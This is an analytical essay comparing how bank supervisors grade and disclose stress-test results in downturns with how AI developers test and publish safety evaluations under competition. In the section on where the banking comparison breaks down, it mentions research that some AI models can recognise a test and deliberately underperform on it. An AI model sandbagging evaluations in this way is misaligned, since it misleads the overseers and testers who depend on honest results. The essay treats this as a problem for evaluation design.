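American banks' business loans fell by about 23 per cent after inflation between 1989 and 1992, then grew by about 50 per cent between 1993 and 1998. *Did U.S. Bank Supervisors Get Tougher during the Credit Crunch?* (Berger, Kyle and Scalise, 2001) analysed about 107,000 examination grades from 1986 to 1998 to find out whether examiners had contributed to these swings. Its statistical model predicted each grade from the bank's previous grade, its accounts and the economy of its state. The paper then tested whether banks received worse grades from 1989 to 1992 than the same banks would have received from 1986 to 1988.

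The grades were slightly worse. For a small New England bank whose last grade was 2, the chance of rising to a 1 fell from 9.4 to 6.9 per cent, and that of dropping to a 3 rose from 1.7 to 2.4 per cent. About 3 per cent of banks received a worse grade than they would have under the earlier standards. A similar share received a better grade in the boom than they would have under the standards of the crunch.

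The size of the effect depends on the model. When Berger and colleagues distinguished only satisfactory grades (1 or 2) from unsatisfactory ones, a typical bank's chance of a satisfactory grade fell much more during the crunch, from 74 to 65 per cent.

Examiners also mark individual loans as doubtful. When they marked an extra 1 per cent of a bank's assets, the bank later cut its business loans by only about 0.08 per cent of assets, so harsher supervision explains little of the fall in lending.

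Supervisors did openly relax their standards in March 1993, but the recession had ended two years earlier. They wanted to encourage lending, which is also the motive in Shapiro and Zeng's model. Among other things, the federal agencies let well-rated banks make some loans to small businesses with minimal paperwork.

Krainer and Lopez, in *Do Supervisory Rating Standards Change Over Time?*, found larger swings in the grades of bank holding companies. They studied 7,045 grades given to 2,077 companies between 1988 and 2004, and estimated how strict examiners were each year after allowing for each company's size, profits, capital, bad loans and previous grade. Standards were tough from 1989 to 1992, easy from 1993 to 1998 and tougher again from 1999 to 2004.

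By these estimates, a company with a 20 per cent chance of a grade of 3 or worse under 1988 standards would have had a chance of about 35 per cent in 1990 and 9 per cent in 1996, given the same accounts and previous grade. About 15 per cent of the grades that examiners gave in tough years would have been better in easy ones.

The timing fits the economic cycle only loosely. Standards were tightening by 1999, when the economy was booming, and stayed fairly tight after the 2001 recession ended. Adding economic growth to the model hardly changed the pattern. Krainer and Lopez note that much else happened in these years, including a wave of mergers and a 1991 law that required supervisors to intervene earlier at weak banks. Their method can't separate a change in examiners' attitudes from other factors missing from the model that affected all companies in a given year.

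### A stricter examiner or a riskier bank

Even if a bank's loans look equally good on paper, more of its borrowers are likely to default when unemployment is 9 per cent than when it is 4 per cent. If an examiner gives the bank a worse grade at 9 per cent, the grade could reflect the higher risk, a change in the examiner's standard, or both.

*Estimating Changes in Supervisory Standards and Their Economic Effects* (Bassett, Lee and Spiller, 2013) examines bank grades from 1991 to 2011. Given banks' own accounts and local conditions, supervisors appeared very strict in mid-2009, with the equivalent of 15 to 20 per cent of banks graded one notch too low. Most of this strictness disappeared when the model also included national unemployment, interest rates, house prices and similar factors. In this fuller model, about 5 per cent of banks had grades one notch worse than expected in 1991, and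 again in 2008. From early 2009 to mid-2011, grades were close to what the model predicted.

The grades are supposed to measure a bank's condition in absolute terms, regardless of the business cycle. Taken literally, that standard supports the larger figure, because examiners marked banks down for the state of the economy. But a grade that ignored mass unemployment would be a poor guide to whether a bank was about to fail, which supports the smaller figure. Neither figure is evidence that examiners were unusually soft at the depth of the crisis.

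The evidence from the milder recession of 2001 is mixed. Bassett and colleagues used a second method that allowed the weight examiners put on each part of a bank's accounts to change over time. Their results suggest that supervisors became more tolerant of risk during that recession and probably downgraded fewer banks as a result. However, Krainer and Lopez found that standards for holding companies were stricter in 2001 than in the late 1990s.

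Slow decisions could also make examiners look tough in a downturn. Examiners often put off a downgrade for several quarters because they fear being wrong or being challenged by the bank's managers, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Let the Light Shine on Bank Supervisors' Examination Ratings* (2024). Suppose a bank deserves a 3 in the last year of a boom but keeps its 2 until a recession makes the problem undeniable. Studies that forecast each grade from the previous one will predict that most banks graded 2 stay there, so a cluster of overdue downgrades may look like a sudden rise in standards even if examiners are only correcting grades that were too soft during the boom.

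### State examiners and the local economy

The clearest sign that supervisors grade more softly in downturns comes from comparing state and federal examiners, who take turns inspecting many state-licensed American banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this rotation to compare the grades the two gave the same banks between 1996 and 2010. Because the schedule determines whose turn it is, the banks should not be in worse shape, on average, when federal examiners inspect them.

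Federal examiners made 62 per cent of the downgrades and 69 per cent of downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse. State examiners made 55 per cent of the upgrades, partly reversing the federal downgrades.

The gap widened when the local economy was weak, and local unemployment explained more of it than any other factor. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that state regulators go easier on banks partly because they care about local businesses and jobs. States with less money and fewer skilled staff were also easier on banks. The researchers found no evidence that examiners were hoping for jobs at the banks they inspected.

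However, a wider gap doesn't prove that state examiners relax their standards when local unemployment rises. They may tighten them, but by less than federal examiners do. Suppose state examiners would downgrade 10 of 100 banks in good times and 14 in bad times, while federal examiners would downgrade 15 and 25. The gap grows from 5 banks to 11, even though both groups have become harsher. The finding is therefore compatible with the studies of national standards.

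The state examiners' leniency did harm and had no obvious benefit to borrowers. In states where the gap between state and federal grades was larger, more banks failed, and more of those that had received public capital in the crisis were unable to repay it. Loan growth was no higher after state examinations than after federal ones. This comparison is limited, because a bank that expects a federal examiner within 18 months has little time to take advantage of a lenient state one. The rotation also covers only banks whose last grade was 1 or 2, so it doesn't show how state examiners treat banks already in serious trouble.

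Agarwal and colleagues also found that the same banks reported more bad loans under federal examiners. This is a problem for all the studies that compare grades with accounts. If a soft examiner lets a bank hide its bad loans, the accounts look healthy and a good grade looks deserved, so the comparison would not show the leniency. *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) likewise finds that stricter supervision during the financial crisis made banks recognise more of their losses. Examiners who appear tough in downturns may therefore still be somewhat soft about which losses banks have to report.

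This leniency also reduces the information outsiders get. A supervisor that publishes nothing about a bank can still affect what investors learn, because investors read the accounts its examiners have accepted.

### Which banks get the tough stress tests

Research on stress tests has looked more at differences between banks than between years. A 2020 study by Bird and co-authors, which Shapiro and Zeng cite, found that American tests were soft on large banks and tough on poorly capitalised ones, and that this affected how much capital banks raised and how much they paid out to shareholders.

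*Bank Stress Testing* (Schneider, Strahan and Yang, 2020) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about size. It finds that the large trading banks, which governments would be least willing to let fail, face the toughest tests. The Federal Reserve's models projected bigger losses than the banks' own models, and the gap was wider at the large trading banks than at others by almost 1.5 per cent of risk-weighted assets, according to the researchers' summary of the paper. These banks were also more likely to fail a test than others with the same projected capital. Supervisors could fail a bank for poor planning as well as for low capital.

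A wide gap between the two models could mean that the Federal Reserve was harsh on the trading banks or that those banks were unusually optimistic about themselves. The higher failure rate is stronger evidence of harshness, but it could also reflect real faults in how complex banks plan for a crisis. If the trading banks did face stricter standards, that would fit Shapiro and Zeng's prediction that a regulator has less reason to be soft on a bank whose failure would do wide damage. Bird and co-authors' result on large banks would count against that prediction.

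Neither finding shows whether supervisors grade banks more softly in downturns. Regular American stress tests began after the financial crisis, and the only recession since then was the brief one of 2020, so researchers comparing pass rates in recessions and booms would have very few cases.

### A formula that softens the shock

There is one respect in which American stress tests do become milder in bad times, and the Federal Reserve announces it in advance. Its policy statement on scenario design, which it adopted in 2013 and amended in 2019, says that unemployment in the severe scenario will normally rise by 3 to 5 percentage points. If that would leave the rate below 10 per cent, the scenario will normally raise it to at least 10. If u is the unemployment rate at the start and s is the chosen rise of 3 to 5 points, the smallest rise that meets both conditions is

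max(s, 10 − u).

| Unemployment at the start | Rise in the scenario | Peak |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 6 points | 10% |
| 6% | 4 to 5 points | 10% to 11% |
| 8% | 3 to 5 points | 11% to 13% |

At 4 per cent unemployment, a rise of 5 points would reach only 9 per cent, so the scenario adds a sixth point to reach 10 per cent. At 8 per cent, a rise of 3 points is enough. The formula also made the rise slightly smaller in the 2026 scenario than in 2025, at 5.5 points rather than 5.9, because actual unemployment was slightly higher by then.

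Banks can end a stress test with lower capital ratios in a recession than in a good year, even if the recession scenario adds a smaller shock. Suppose a bank has a capital ratio of 12 per cent when unemployment is 4 per cent, and the ratio falls by half a point for each further point of unemployment. A scenario that raises unemployment by 6 points takes the ratio down to 9 per cent. If a real recession then pushes unemployment to 8 per cent, the bank's actual ratio falls to 10 per cent. A scenario that adds another 4 points takes it to 8 per cent, and one that adds 6 points would take it to 7 per cent.

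The formula matters more for the capital that supervisors require. The Federal Reserve sets each large bank's requirement at 4.5 per cent plus the projected fall in its capital ratio, or plus 2.5 points if the projected fall is smaller than that. Ignoring an allowance for dividends, the bank in the example needs 7.5 per cent in the good year, when the projected fall is 3 points. In the recession the projected fall is 2 points, so the 2.5-point floor applies and the bank needs 7 per cent. It can use the half-point difference to absorb losses or keep lending.

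The smaller shock is lenient in that a weak bank passes more easily than it would under a constant shock. But it applies to every bank, and the formula is public, so investors can see how much milder the shock is. They also still get separate figures for each bank, so the results need not be less informative. By contrast, passing a bank known to be bad, as the regulator in Shapiro and Zeng's model sometimes does, would mislead investors about that bank.

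The formula leaves the Federal Reserve some discretion. When unemployment is 8 per cent, the Fed can choose a peak from 11 to 13 per cent, a range that changes the example bank's capital by a full point. Under the policy statement, the rise in unemployment should be larger when a long expansion has built up risks and smaller early in a recovery. It may be less than 4 points if the job market is improving and banks have already written off the losses from the earlier rise in unemployment. In the extra test of late 2020, when actual unemployment was above 8 per cent, unemployment peaked at 12.5 per cent in one scenario, well above the formula's minimum.

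### What the changes of 2025 and 2026 leave open

The Federal Reserve has since told outsiders more about how it builds its tests. It began publishing the general form of its models in 2019 and added their numerical estimates in 2025. The September 2026 reforms add yearly public comment and two-year averaging.

Publishing stress-test models makes it harder for supervisors to be quietly lenient. If they assumed lower losses on office loans to help banks through a property slump, analysts could see the change and banks' critics could object to it. But publishing the models also makes them easier for banks to game.

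Averaging a bank's stress test results over two years makes its capital requirement rise more slowly in a crisis and fall more slowly afterwards. Suppose the bank's projected fall in capital is 3 points one year and 6 the next, after its loans have gone bad. Without averaging, the addition to its minimum requirement doubles to 6 points just when capital is hardest to raise. With averaging, it rises to 4.5. If the projected fall returns to 3 points in the third year, the addition stays at 4.5 instead of dropping to 3. Investors lose no information if the Federal Reserve publishes each year's figures separately. If they saw only the average, they would find it harder to tell that the bank had suddenly become weaker.

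Both reforms concern how supervisors build and use the annual test. The Federal Reserve can still choose how much detail to publish in a crisis. Outsiders who knew the models could not work out an unpublished result, because they would also need the confidential data on each bank's loans.

Yearly public consultation on the scenarios may even make a separate crisis analysis more likely, because a scenario is already months old when the results come out and events may overtake it, as they did in 2020. Since 2024 the Federal Reserve has also run exploratory scenarios, which do not affect any bank's capital requirement. In a future crisis, it could therefore analyze the recession under way and publish only totals, as it did in June 2020.

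## Which of the banking arguments apply to AI safety tests

AI developers must decide how much of their safety test results to publish, a choice much like the one bank supervisors face in a crisis. These tests check whether an AI model has dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, or behaves unsafely. Developers usually run them before releasing a model.

Economists have only begun to apply disclosure theory to AI safety tests. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) still identified a lot of room for game-theoretic work on them. Some newer work studies a different problem. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (2026), for example, uses Kamenica and Gentzkow's persuasion theory, but the sender is an AI system trying to influence its user, not a regulator designing a test.

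*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes safety requirements, such as independent audits and limits on the speed of deployment, that tighten when AI capabilities are advancing quickly across the industry and relax in calmer periods. The proposal varies how strict the requirements are, not how much developers publish. No published theory appears to address whether developers should reveal more or less about safety as conditions change, so any answer drawn from the bank models is an inference.

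### What bad times could mean for AI

Bad times for AI could mean intense competition between developers, a fall in the average safety of AI models, or financial strain.

Competition is likely to be fiercest when progress is fast, so the dangerous period in AI may look more like a credit boom than a banking crisis. That weakens one argument for lenient tests. Supervisors may test banks less strictly in a slump because the economy is short of credit, but a surge in AI progress creates no similar shortage.

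Financial strain could raise or lower risk, since a developer short of money may cut back on safety work or develop more slowly. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most tasks. In their model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner on average. The effect on the likelihood of catastrophe depends on whether the market is above a critical size, beyond which firms race even though they expect success to leave them worse off.

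A fall in average safety is the closest match to the run model, in which bad times mean that few banks are sound.

### Helping careful developers stand out

Suppose customers would pay 100 for an AI model they knew to be safe and 40 for an unsafe one. A careful developer spends 60 on its model and a careless one spends 30. Without test results, customers pay the average value.

| Share of AI models that are safe | Price without results | Careful developer's profit | Careless developer's profit |
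|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 88 | 28 | 58 |
| 50% | 70 | 10 | 40 |
| 20% | 52 | −8 | 22 |

If customers could see each model's results, the careful developer would earn 40 and the careless one 10, whatever share of models is safe. Without results, careful developers lose money once fewer than a third of models are safe. Customers then distrust all developers, and publishing each model's results rescues the careful ones, much as naming the sound banks during a run rescues those banks.

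In good times, however, withholding results is useful only in the run model, where it saves weak banks that are still worth keeping. In the AI example, it keeps unsafe models in use and makes carelessness more profitable than care, even when 80 per cent of models are safe. Developers who notice this may become careless. Publishing is therefore more urgent when average safety is low, but the argument for it also applies in good times.

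*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) reviews research from other markets suggesting that well-designed disclosure and certification improve the quality of products on sale. Sellers have reason to publicise flattering results and withhold the rest, so the results AI developers choose to publish may not help customers much.

The example also assumes that customers will pay for safety. A bank's creditors care about its condition because they may lose money, but much of the harm from an unsafe AI model could fall on outsiders, such as a hospital that a criminal uses the model to attack. If customers would pay only 10 more for a safe model, the developer would not recover the extra 30 it costs to make. Publication would then have to encourage safety through governments, courts or insurers. Mehta also notes that AI lacks a market in which those who deal with a developer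 continually reprice its risk.

### When a failed test helps a rival

A developer whose model fails a test may have to delay its release, and a less careful rival may take its customers. Suppose releasing the model immediately would cause an expected harm of 10, while fixing it first would reduce this to 2. If the rival takes the market during the delay, its model will cause a harm of 16. When the chance of this is q, the expected harm from delay is

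2(1 − q) + 16q = 2 + 14q.

Delay is better unless q is above 4/7, or about 57 per cent.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that the advantage of being first can lead firms to deploy AI too soon, especially when their technologies are similar. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who fell behind became less careful. If people in the industry behave the same way, delay could also make the developer that loses ground less careful.

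But this is an argument for leniency, like the case for passing a weak bank so that it keeps lending, and it gives no reason to hide the result. If the authorities also tested the rival and published its worse score, some customers might wait for the safer model, which would reduce q. The argument is strongest when the rival is in another country and the authorities cannot test it or block its release.

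### Where the comparison with banks breaks down

A solvent bank can fail because its lenders believe it will. Reporting that an AI model is hazardous does not make it hazardous, and one customer's departure does not make the model more dangerous for the others. Most of the argument that publication could start a run therefore does not apply to AI. A developer could still lose its funding if investors panicked, and might then cut its safety staff, but this risk depends on how it raises money.

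The case for pooling is also weaker. A strong bank's surplus can cover a weak bank's shortfall, but the hazards of AI models do not cancel out this way. If one model has no chance of causing a serious accident and another has a 10 per cent chance, giving both the same grade leaves the second just as dangerous and may attract more users to it.

Bank supervisors also run their own tests, whereas AI developers often run or shape the tests of their own models. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) compares this with credit ratings before 2008, when bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds. It cites a finding that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its AI on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, before releasing Llama 4. Chatbot Arena does not measure safety, but the same practice could distort a safety test. If 27 versions were equally good and each score was typically wrong by 10 points,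 the best score would be about 20 points too high on average.

Publishing more detail cannot correct for unreported failed attempts. The developer would have to disclose every attempt, or someone else would have to run the test. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for rigorous outside assessment of leading AI companies. Even an independent tester faces a problem that bank supervisors do not, because some AI models can recognise a test and deliberately underperform on it, according to research Mehta cites.

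Finally, AI has no lender of last resort. A central bank can supply cash in a banking panic, but Mehta points out that no equivalent tool exists once a dangerous AI system has spread. The lack of a backstop can be a reason to publish less in banking, but for AI it is a stronger reason to look for hazards early and warn the people who can reduce them, because the damage may be impossible to repair later.

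Judge, in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, repeats the point that bank regulators are reluctant to uncover problems they cannot contain. A government that depended on an AI model and had no replacement might likewise prefer not to learn that the model was unsafe.

### What rivals know about each other's progress

The closest thing to a bank run in AI may be a race in which each developer cuts corners because it expects the others to. Theories of such races cover how information about rivals' capabilities affects the risk of disaster, but they do not cover the publication of safety results.

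*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

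A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. If e is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams and both capabilities are public. A team that trails by Δ can win only by reducing its safety to just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety level. Winning is then worth about s − Δ, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The leader can therefore stay ahead by choosing the s at which these are equal:

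s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1.

If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(1 + e), again up to a maximum of 1. Suppose e is 1 and µ is 2.

| Capabilities of the two teams | Risk of disaster if each knows only its own | Risk of disaster if both are public |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 1.2 | 25% | 70% |
| 1.0 and 0.1 | 50% | 10% |

Making the teams' capabilities public raises the risk when the teams are close, because the leader has to cut corners on safety to stay ahead. When they are far apart, it lowers the risk because a weak leader can see that nobody is about to catch it. Averaged over all possible capabilities, the risk is 33 per cent when each team knows only its own capability and 42 per cent when capabilities are public. If the teams do not know their own capabilities either, both choose full safety and the risk is zero.

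In this theory, the risk is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, but private knowledge is not always safer than public knowledge. If e and µ are both 0.5, the risk is 78 per cent with private information and 67 per cent with public information. The lower µ makes cutting corners a more effective way to win, and a low-capability team takes large risks if it cannot see how weak its rival is.

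Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their version, two states compete for a powerful military technology. If their scores are k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

exp(mk₁) / [exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)].

The number m measures how decisive a small lead is. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55 per cent chance of winning when m is 1 and an 88 per cent chance when m is 10.

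Suppose enmity (e) is 0.9 and the states know they are equally capable. Each then chooses a safety level of 2/(m × e), up to a maximum of 1. That level is 0.44 when m is 5 and 0.22 when m is 10, so the risk of disaster rises from 56 to 78 per cent. When m is low, a state gains little by cutting corners, even against a close rival. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that, with the same enmity and across all capabilities between 0 and 1.44, public information is riskier than private information only when m is above about 6.

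They argue that races become more decisive as the technology nears completion, as happened with the atomic bomb. They therefore advise being open about capabilities early and keeping them private near the end. Secrecy can also do harm. In the late 1950s, the United States wrongly believed that it was far behind the Soviet Union in long-range missiles and rushed to build its own. By 1961, the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4.

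This is a form of state-dependent disclosure, but of capability. A test showing that an AI model refuses 99 per cent of dangerous requests reveals little about who is ahead, so these results give no direct reason to withhold it.

Both theories also leave out the possibility that rivals watch each other and slow down together. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that would each stop developing a risky technology if the other did. If each can quickly see that the other has stopped, both eventually stop. If detection is too slow, they may race until disaster strikes. But faster detection can backfire when the firms only partly trust each other, because each may wait for the other to stop first.

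*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a related model in which firms can slow down without stopping for good. At intermediate levels of risk, either racing or restraint can sustain itself, much as either a run or calm can at a bank. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest AI models. For example, suppose two firms have agreed to keep pace with safety research, which advances at half their top speed. If one secretly races for six months, it gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed work before its rival can react.

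### When a safety warning reveals progress

Some safety tests reveal an AI model's capabilities because those capabilities are the hazard being tested. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software. The warning helped defenders fix the flaws, but it also revealed to rivals that such a model existed.

Haotian Ding (not the Ding who modelled share traders) studies this problem in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026). A developer finds proof of a hazard and decides whether to publish a warning. The warning proves that the hazard exists but does not directly show how advanced the developer is. Defenders respond by reducing the danger, while a rival decides whether to speed up its own research.

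In the paper's example, speeding up gains the rival 10 if the developer is advanced and nothing if it is not. Either way, speeding up reduces the rival's payoff by 3, and by another 3 once the hazard is confirmed, because of the extra risk of an accident. With the hazard confirmed, the rival speeds up only if it thinks there is at least a 60 per cent chance that the developer is advanced.

If every developer with dangerous findings published them, the rival would always speed up, because 70 per cent of those developers are advanced. But an advanced developer loses 3 if the rival speeds up, while a less advanced one loses only 1, so advanced developers withhold their findings more often. A published warning is therefore weaker evidence that the developer is advanced, and the rival speeds up only some of the time.

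The same formulas can be used to work out how the amount published should change with competition, though Ding does not ask this. The table shows what happens when the rival's gain from catching up rises from 10 to 12, assuming publishing is worth 4 to the developer before subtracting its costs.

| | Gain of 10 | Gain of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced developers that publish a dangerous finding | 18% | 11% |
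| Other developers that publish one | 28% | 26% |
| Chance that a public warning makes the rival speed up | 61% | 89% |
| Effect of warnings on the chance of an accident (percentage points) | −0.024 | +0.017 |

With the larger gain, public warnings do more harm by speeding up the rival than good by alerting defenders. Paying developers to publish more can have the same effect. If the gain stays at 10 but publishing is worth 7 instead of 4, the rival speeds up after every warning, and warnings again make an accident more likely.

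A confidential channel to defenders works better in this example, even though it reaches fewer of them. When developers can choose between the channel and a public warning, the chance that a public warning makes the rival speed up drops from 61 to 8 per cent. The reduction in accident risk becomes more than six times as large. The chance stays at 8 per cent if the rival's gain rises to 12.

Intense competition can therefore justify reporting some findings confidentially instead of issuing public warnings. This is the clearest AI counterpart to the advice to reveal less in bad times, but it applies only to results that reveal progress. There is a similar case for waiting until defenders have fixed a problem before publishing details that would help attackers.

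Confidential reports do not help customers identify careful developers. Publishing information about the test itself is one way to limit that loss. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that companies relying on test results to show they comply with regulations should disclose how the tests work, who designed them and whether the AI model might have seen the questions in training. The companies would not necessarily have to publish questions still in use.

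## Whether competition has changed how AI developers test and report

Competition may lead AI developers to cut corners on safety or keep findings from each other. If so, they would test and publish less when rivals are close. The record of 2025 and 2026 only partly supports this. Some developers tested new models for only a few days, and Anthropic loosened its main safety promise partly because of competition. Yet Anthropic also published more about risk in 2026 than before, although competition was no less intense.

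### Days instead of months

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had cut its safety testing from months to days. The newspaper's eight sources also said testing had fewer resources and was less thorough, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reports that testers had six months with GPT-4 in 2023 but sometimes less than a week with newer models.

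OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. That could explain much of the reduction in testing time, since a computer can do in a day what once took people weeks. But it does not address the complaint about resources, and automation helps less when testers have to work out why a model did something odd.

Outside testers have also had little time, though the figures do not follow a clear trend. Most of the figures below come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, and the last comes from METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models.

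| Model | Release | Tester | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | Outside groups | "A number of weeks" |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |

The American government's testing centre had about a week with each Opus model, so only the British testers got less time. Apollo Research, a private testing group, received its first version of Opus 4.6 twelve days before the launch. It declined to give a formal assessment because it would have needed much longer to develop the right experiments.

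A test can be limited by a lack of hard tasks as well as by a lack of time. When METR (2026) tried Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June, it could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities because it had too few tasks that were hard enough. Another week with the same tasks would not have helped. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic provided METR with scores on 212 benchmarks, questionnaire answers and an interview with a staff member. This information can make up for a short test, but METR then has to rely on what the company tells it. Anthropic could also edit METR's draft summary, although METR approved the final text.

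### Reports that came late or not at all

Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without publishing anything about its safety tests, according to *Open Letter Background Information*, a timeline by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development. Google's head of product for Gemini called the release "experimental". Google published the model card, a document describing the model and its tests, 22 days after the release. TIME found that the eight-page card had only a brief section on safety.

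Critics told Fortune (2025) that Google had broken promises it made to the US government in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, told TIME that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including the British institute, had examined the model. If so, the public report was late even though the tests had been done.

Other developers also published little that spring. Meta's card for Llama 4 had about as little detail as Google's, and OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model", as Fortune (2025) reported in August. Words like "experimental" and "frontier" let the developer decide when its promise applies. A company may skip a report because it is in a hurry or because it honestly thinks a minor model doesn't need one.

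A year later, Anthropic published a 244-page system card, a longer kind of model card, for Claude Mythos Preview, which it had decided not to release generally. *The Deferral Trap* calls this an unusual step. The publication is hard to reconcile with the idea that competition makes every developer publish less, although a long card may not be informative, and Anthropic's practice in 2026 cannot show that Google or Meta improved.

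### What developers may do when a rival takes risks

Competition has most clearly affected developers' written safety policies. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and judge that its adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

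The public would therefore learn that OpenAI had changed its requirements. The announcement does not say that OpenAI would publish the evidence about its rival or the test results behind the decision.

In the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind set a looser condition, saying that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. The company aimed to inform governments if a model posed a serious unmitigated risk to public safety, but did not promise to tell the public if competition led it to hold back a safeguard.

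Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) barred the company from training or deploying models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this rule with plans for itself and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. It said it could not commit to following the recommendations alone. According to Semafor, an Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

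In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

The policy sets out what Anthropic will do in three competitive situations. The first two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. The promises do not cover the case in the last row of the table.

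| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Every competitor at this level can make such an argument | Delay until its own safety is at least as good as theirs |
| A rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Try hard to match it, but not necessarily delay |
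| Rivals are close and at least one is careless | No promise to delay |

Anthropic firmly promises to delay when it has a comfortable lead or careful rivals, but not in the kind of race where the temptation to cut corners is greatest. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too.

By contrast, Anthropic must disclose more if it decides that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry but goes ahead partly because rivals' systems would create much of that risk anyway. Its next risk report must explain how its capabilities and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision and what benefits it expects from continuing. The report must also describe the company's efforts to warn the public and encourage regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must approve the report.

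Readers need those details because developers can easily abuse an argument based on what rivals do. If 100 criminals want an AI model's help with an attack and 80 of them could already get it from a rival's model, a new release helps only 20 more. But if two developers have equally dangerous models and each assumes the other will release, each can say that its own release adds nothing, even though together they help all 100.

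Anthropic's rule is thus more lenient when competition is intense, but it also requires the company to disclose more. A bank supervisor would do something similar by lowering the minimum capital ratio in a crisis while publishing every bank's figures. The comparison is limited because Anthropic writes its own rule, can change it, and may redact trade secrets from the report.

### Evidence that could help rivals

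A developer's wish to keep information from rivals had a more direct effect in November 2026. METR staff had spent over eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they took no payment, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

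METR published its conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence its evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential details because they might help rival developers move faster. METR had the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

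In this case, Anthropic gave competition as its reason for withholding evidence about a risk. The evidence was mostly about how fast Anthropic was advancing and by what means, so the case resembles the exception for test results that reveal progress. But the worry is that AI research will speed up beyond anyone's control, so evidence of this risk is hard to separate from evidence of how far ahead the developer is.

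Anthropic's redactions may stop rivals from copying its methods, but Anthropic let METR publish the conclusion that Anthropic is advancing quickly. The redactions therefore do nothing to prevent the danger in Haotian Ding's model of safety warnings, which is that a rival speeds up when it learns of such progress.

Outsiders cannot easily check METR's report because some of its evidence is redacted. METR's main public measure put the speed-up at 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, but including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR as implying that the redacted evidence is stronger than the public evidence. He accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the report at all, but wants Congress to see the full version.

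#### Just below two

The public version of Anthropic's own August 2026 risk report had left out information in a subtler way. Under Anthropic's policy, AI progress crosses an important threshold if its pace doubles, AI is plausibly a substantial cause, and further acceleration seems likely. The public report said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two, and Anthropic thought that estimate more likely too high than too low. But the private version also said the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

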